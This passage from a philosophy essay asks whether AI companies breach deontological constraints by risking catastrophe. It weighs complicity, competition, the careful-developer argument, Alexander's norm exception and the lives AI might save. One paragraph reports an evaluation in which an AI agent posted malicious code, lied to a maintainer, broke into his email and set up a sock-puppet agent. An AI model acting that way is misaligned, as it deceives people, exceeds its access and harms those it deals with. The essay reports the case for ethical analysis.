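The calculation may overstate the total risk if the risks aren't independent. Suppose every release relies on the same alignment method, and there is a 2% chance that this method fails and causes a catastrophe. The total risk from 35 releases might then be little more than 2%. But later models will be more capable, so a method that was adequate for the first ten could fail on the eleventh.

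### Whether somebody else would do the killing

Defenders of AI development can answer Häggström by denying that the constraint applies to what the companies do, or by granting that it applies and arguing that something outweighs it. An absolutist can accept only the first answer, since she thinks nothing outweighs the constraint.

Someone could deny that AI development falls under the duty not to harm by arguing that the developers wouldn't kill anyone, because the harm would come through the acts of their users or of the AI system itself. The prospectus describes both possibilities. Users could use the models for malware and attacks on infrastructure, and Anthropic warns that misuse in biology could be even worse. Increasingly autonomous systems could also "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

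The denial is somewhat plausible when a user does the harm. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife doesn't kill the person whom the buyer later stabs. But it is hard to say the same of a shopkeeper who sells nerve gas to anyone who asks, knowing that some buyers will probably use it and that they could kill very few people without it. MacAskill and Mogensen's arms dealer, who sells weapons to a murderous dictator, is in a similar position. A general-purpose AI model seems to fall between the knife and the nerve gas, and becomes more like the nerve gas as it gets better at helping people design weapons. The constraint against helping a murderer may be weaker than the constraint against murder, but it would still apply to the seller.

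Where the AI system acts on its own, the denial is much weaker. Newport compares giving hacking tools to an autonomous agent with strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. The owner could not reasonably blame the dog for the harm. *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026) reports a recent case that Christiano described in Toronto. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub. When a person maintaining the code got in the way, the agent lied to him, broke into his email, and set up a second agent, posing as a user, to vouch for the request. If an agent like this isn't morally responsible for what it does, no responsible person comes between its makers and the harm.

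If future systems are instead responsible agents, their makers might compare themselves to the parents of an adult murderer, since nobody accuses those parents of murder. But parents don't choose their child's motives through a training process, and they don't have a child while believing there is a 10% chance that the child will kill everyone.

Developers could also point out that they don't intend any harm. This helps them only if constraints are limited to intended harm, and such constraints would not cover any project that killed everyone by accident.

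### If others would build it anyway

According to The Next Web, Coxon said that researchers inside the companies can see the dangers but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Some company heads have described the technology as bound to arrive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei called the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable". Häggström quotes Altman as saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible".

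The claim that one company would achieve little by stopping is, on its own, a claim about consequences. A constraint applies regardless of how much the agent would achieve by obeying it. If one heir is about to poison a man's tea, another heir may not poison it first. Häggström therefore says that competition explains the companies' behaviour but doesn't excuse it.

On Unruh's view, the reason against doing harm has extra strength only if the act increases somebody's risk. If a rival would take exactly the same risk with exactly the same people, one company's work doesn't increase anyone's risk, so the constraint might not apply. But the second heir's poison doesn't increase anyone's risk either, so the view seems to need a limit. The fact that a person would have been in equal danger from somebody else can't be enough to justify endangering him. The act should at least make him safer or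 benefit him in some other way.

A company that starts developing AI may add to the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose four companies each have an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the total risk 11.5%. If a fifth company with the same independent chance joins them, the total rises to 14.1%. The fifth company adds no risk only if it replaces one of the others, but companies that compete for customers and investors are more likely to speed one another up than to replace one another.

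AI development may also be inevitable if only one company stops, but not if all of them stop together. Christiano told his interviewer that a pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Each company's strongest evidence that the others won't stop is that they haven't stopped, and its own work gives the others the same evidence. Häggström compares this to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

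### A careful developer

A better reply is that a careful company can make everyone safer by taking part in AI development. It might develop safer methods that its rivals copy, persuade governments to regulate, or reach superintelligence before somebody more reckless does. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei gave a similar reason for founding Anthropic. He and his colleagues thought the technology would be so significant that they "needed to do a good job of building it".

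Suppose the other companies have a 20% chance of killing everyone and the careful company would add an independent 5% risk. Whether the careful company lowers the total risk depends on how much it reduces the risk from the others.

| What the careful company does | Risk from the others | Its own risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Joins and makes the others much safer | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
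| Joins and doesn't affect them | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| Joins and speeds up the race | 25% | 5% | 28.8% |

If the company makes its rivals much safer, it raises everyone's chance of survival from 80% to 85.5%. A deontologist might still object that constraints forbid killing one person to prevent five murders, so a company surely may not risk killing people to prevent its rivals from killing them. The moderate who counts a killing as 1,000 deaths would agree, because the company's own risk counts as 400 billion expected deaths, while the reduction in total risk saves only 440 million people in expectation.

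But this objection leaves out a difference between the two cases. A surgeon who kills one patient to save five others sacrifices somebody for other people's benefit, whereas the careful company endangers the same people it protects. The company is more like a doctor whose patient has swallowed a murderer's poison and who has an antidote with a 5% chance of killing him. If the patient is unconscious and nothing safer is available, she may give him the antidote, even though the danger comes from another person's wrongdoing. A constraint that forbade this would protect nobody. The same conclusion seemed right about deflecting a comet. On this view, the reply is that the constraint doesn't apply with its usual force, not merely that the benefits outweigh it.

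To rely on this comparison, the company has to establish that it has no safer way to reduce the risk, just as the doctor may not use a dangerous antidote when a safe one is available. If it could reduce the risk by campaigning for regulation or by researching safety without building more powerful models, it would have to do that instead. The doctor should also ask a patient who is awake, and people can be asked about AI development. Most importantly, the company has to establish that its work lowers the total risk, as the antidote has to work. On the figures in the table, it does so only if it reduces the risk from its rivals from 20% to below 15.8%.

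The industry's history gives reason for doubt. As Häggström tells it, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI then distrusted OpenAI. Each new company could say that the world would be safer if it won than if the others did, so more companies joined the race. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks they now care more about beating each other than about safety. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently announced it would put safety ahead of speed wherever the two conflict, and that it didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on Coxon's resignation.

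Theft could also defeat the plan. Christiano says unsophisticated intruders recently broke into both companies' systems and had enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. A careful company's discoveries may increase the total risk if they leak to careless companies. He therefore thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security.

A careful company might still lower the risk. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, and its influence on other companies' safety practices might reduce the risk more than speeding up AI development increases it. But the people best placed to judge this also have the most to gain from concluding that Anthropic lowers the risk, so they have reason to hold their own estimates to a high standard.

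### Alexander on norms that have stopped working

In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) asks whether people who fear a catastrophe may support the least irresponsible AI company. He uses "deontological bar" to mean a firm rule that someone follows while otherwise trying to do as much good as possible. He justifies such rules by their results. For example, one assassination might do good, but there is always someone with a gun who thinks a given leader is terrible, and far more people believe they can predict an assassination's effects than actually can. Everyone is therefore safer if nobody acts on such predictions.

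He then looks for a general test of which rules to follow. One option is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. This gives the right answer about assassination, but it also implies that Ukraine should disband its army, since the world would be better if every country did. He also considers a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. Ukraine could then keep its army, but he could also mislead his readers for a good cause, because plenty of people already spread mild misinformation online.

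Alexander's final rule forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, except that a person may break a norm that has stopped working if keeping to it would mean cooperating while an enemy defects. The rule lets Ukraine keep its army, because its enemies will keep theirs. It doesn't let Alexander mislead his readers, because other bloggers' misinformation doesn't doom him to lose if he stays honest.

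He concludes that, by this test, supporting a careful AI company does not violate a deontological bar. He argues that any norm against supporting AI companies has already collapsed, since they have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He also sees no group that is refraining from supporting the most reckless companies and would be betrayed by someone who supported the most responsible one. He concludes the same about mass political campaigns against AI, which some people who work with the companies suspect of violating another bar.

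Alexander admits that his rule has an ugly consequence. Someone had polled people on whether it would be right to become a concentration camp guard if one could get away with being only 90% as brutal as the average guard. Under Alexander's rule, taking the job would be excusable, because the norm against it has failed too. He thinks that to refuse, a person would have to act as if everyone else would follow the same rule, but on that assumption he can't see how to justify Ukraine's army. He is also unsure how badly someone has to be losing before the exception applies.

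A deontologist who thinks constraints protect individuals can separate the two cases more easily. A prisoner has a claim against each guard not to be beaten, and it doesn't lapse when other guards ignore it. A soldier defending Ukraine uses force against attackers, who don't have the same claim not to be harmed. The deontologist can therefore refuse the guard's job and accept the soldier's without assuming anything about what everyone else will do. On this view, a company may not endanger innocent people just because others no longer follow the norm against doing so. Alexander's exception takes into account what other people are doing, but most of the people AI endangers are not the company's competitors.

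The guard example is also a problem for the careful company, because the guard too could say that he makes everyone in his charge better off than his replacement would. But his brutality is deliberate and certain, whereas the company's harm would be an accident it was trying to prevent. The example therefore shows that being slightly better than one's replacement isn't a sufficient justification, but it doesn't establish that the company acts wrongly.

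The comparison with disarmament has another weakness. A country that disarms alone may be conquered while its armed neighbour survives, but if a company stops and its rival builds an AI that kills everyone, the rival's staff die too. Stopping is like disarming alone only to the extent that the technology works as its makers hope, so the exception is least convincing to people who think AI is most dangerous.

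### The lives that AI might save

Amodei also thinks there is a 75% chance that things will go "really, really well". Fortune (2025) describes an interview in which he connected his urgency about AI's benefits with the death of his father. If advanced AI cures diseases, more people die with every delay, and a constraint against endangering people has to be weighed against the deaths that caution would allow.

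When the argument is used in this way, the benefits are supposed to outweigh the constraint, so an absolutist can't accept it and a moderate can accept it only if the risk is low. On a more ambitious version, the constraint has less force than usual because the people a catastrophe might kill are also the people AI might cure. But they don't all gain equally. Someone with a terminal illness might accept a 10% risk of death for a good chance of a cure. A healthy ten-year-old, who would probably live for another seventy years anyway, has far less reason to accept it. The careful company could claim to improve everyone's chances of survival, but a company that relies on cures to justify the risk has to put the child at risk partly for the patient's sake.

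In addition, only benefits that require the dangerous systems count in the argument. Newport thinks that most of what people want from language models doesn't depend on long-running agents with powerful tools and little supervision, and that companies could stop working on those agents while losing almost none of their projected revenue. Newport probably underestimates how much autonomous systems could contribute to medical research, but a hospital doesn't need superintelligence to read scans with an AI model.

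Finally, a pause would only delay the benefits. About 60 million people die in the world each year. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 60 million deaths, the same number expected from a 0.75% chance of killing all eight billion people. Someone who weighed consequences alone, and counted only people alive now, should therefore accept the delay if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A moderate who counts each killing as 1,000 deaths should accept it even if it reduced the risk by only one in 100,000. These figures assume that every developer waits, which one company can't bring about alone. But if they all did, and used the year to reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, they would save 80 million lives in expectation, while at most 60 million people would die whom AI could have saved.
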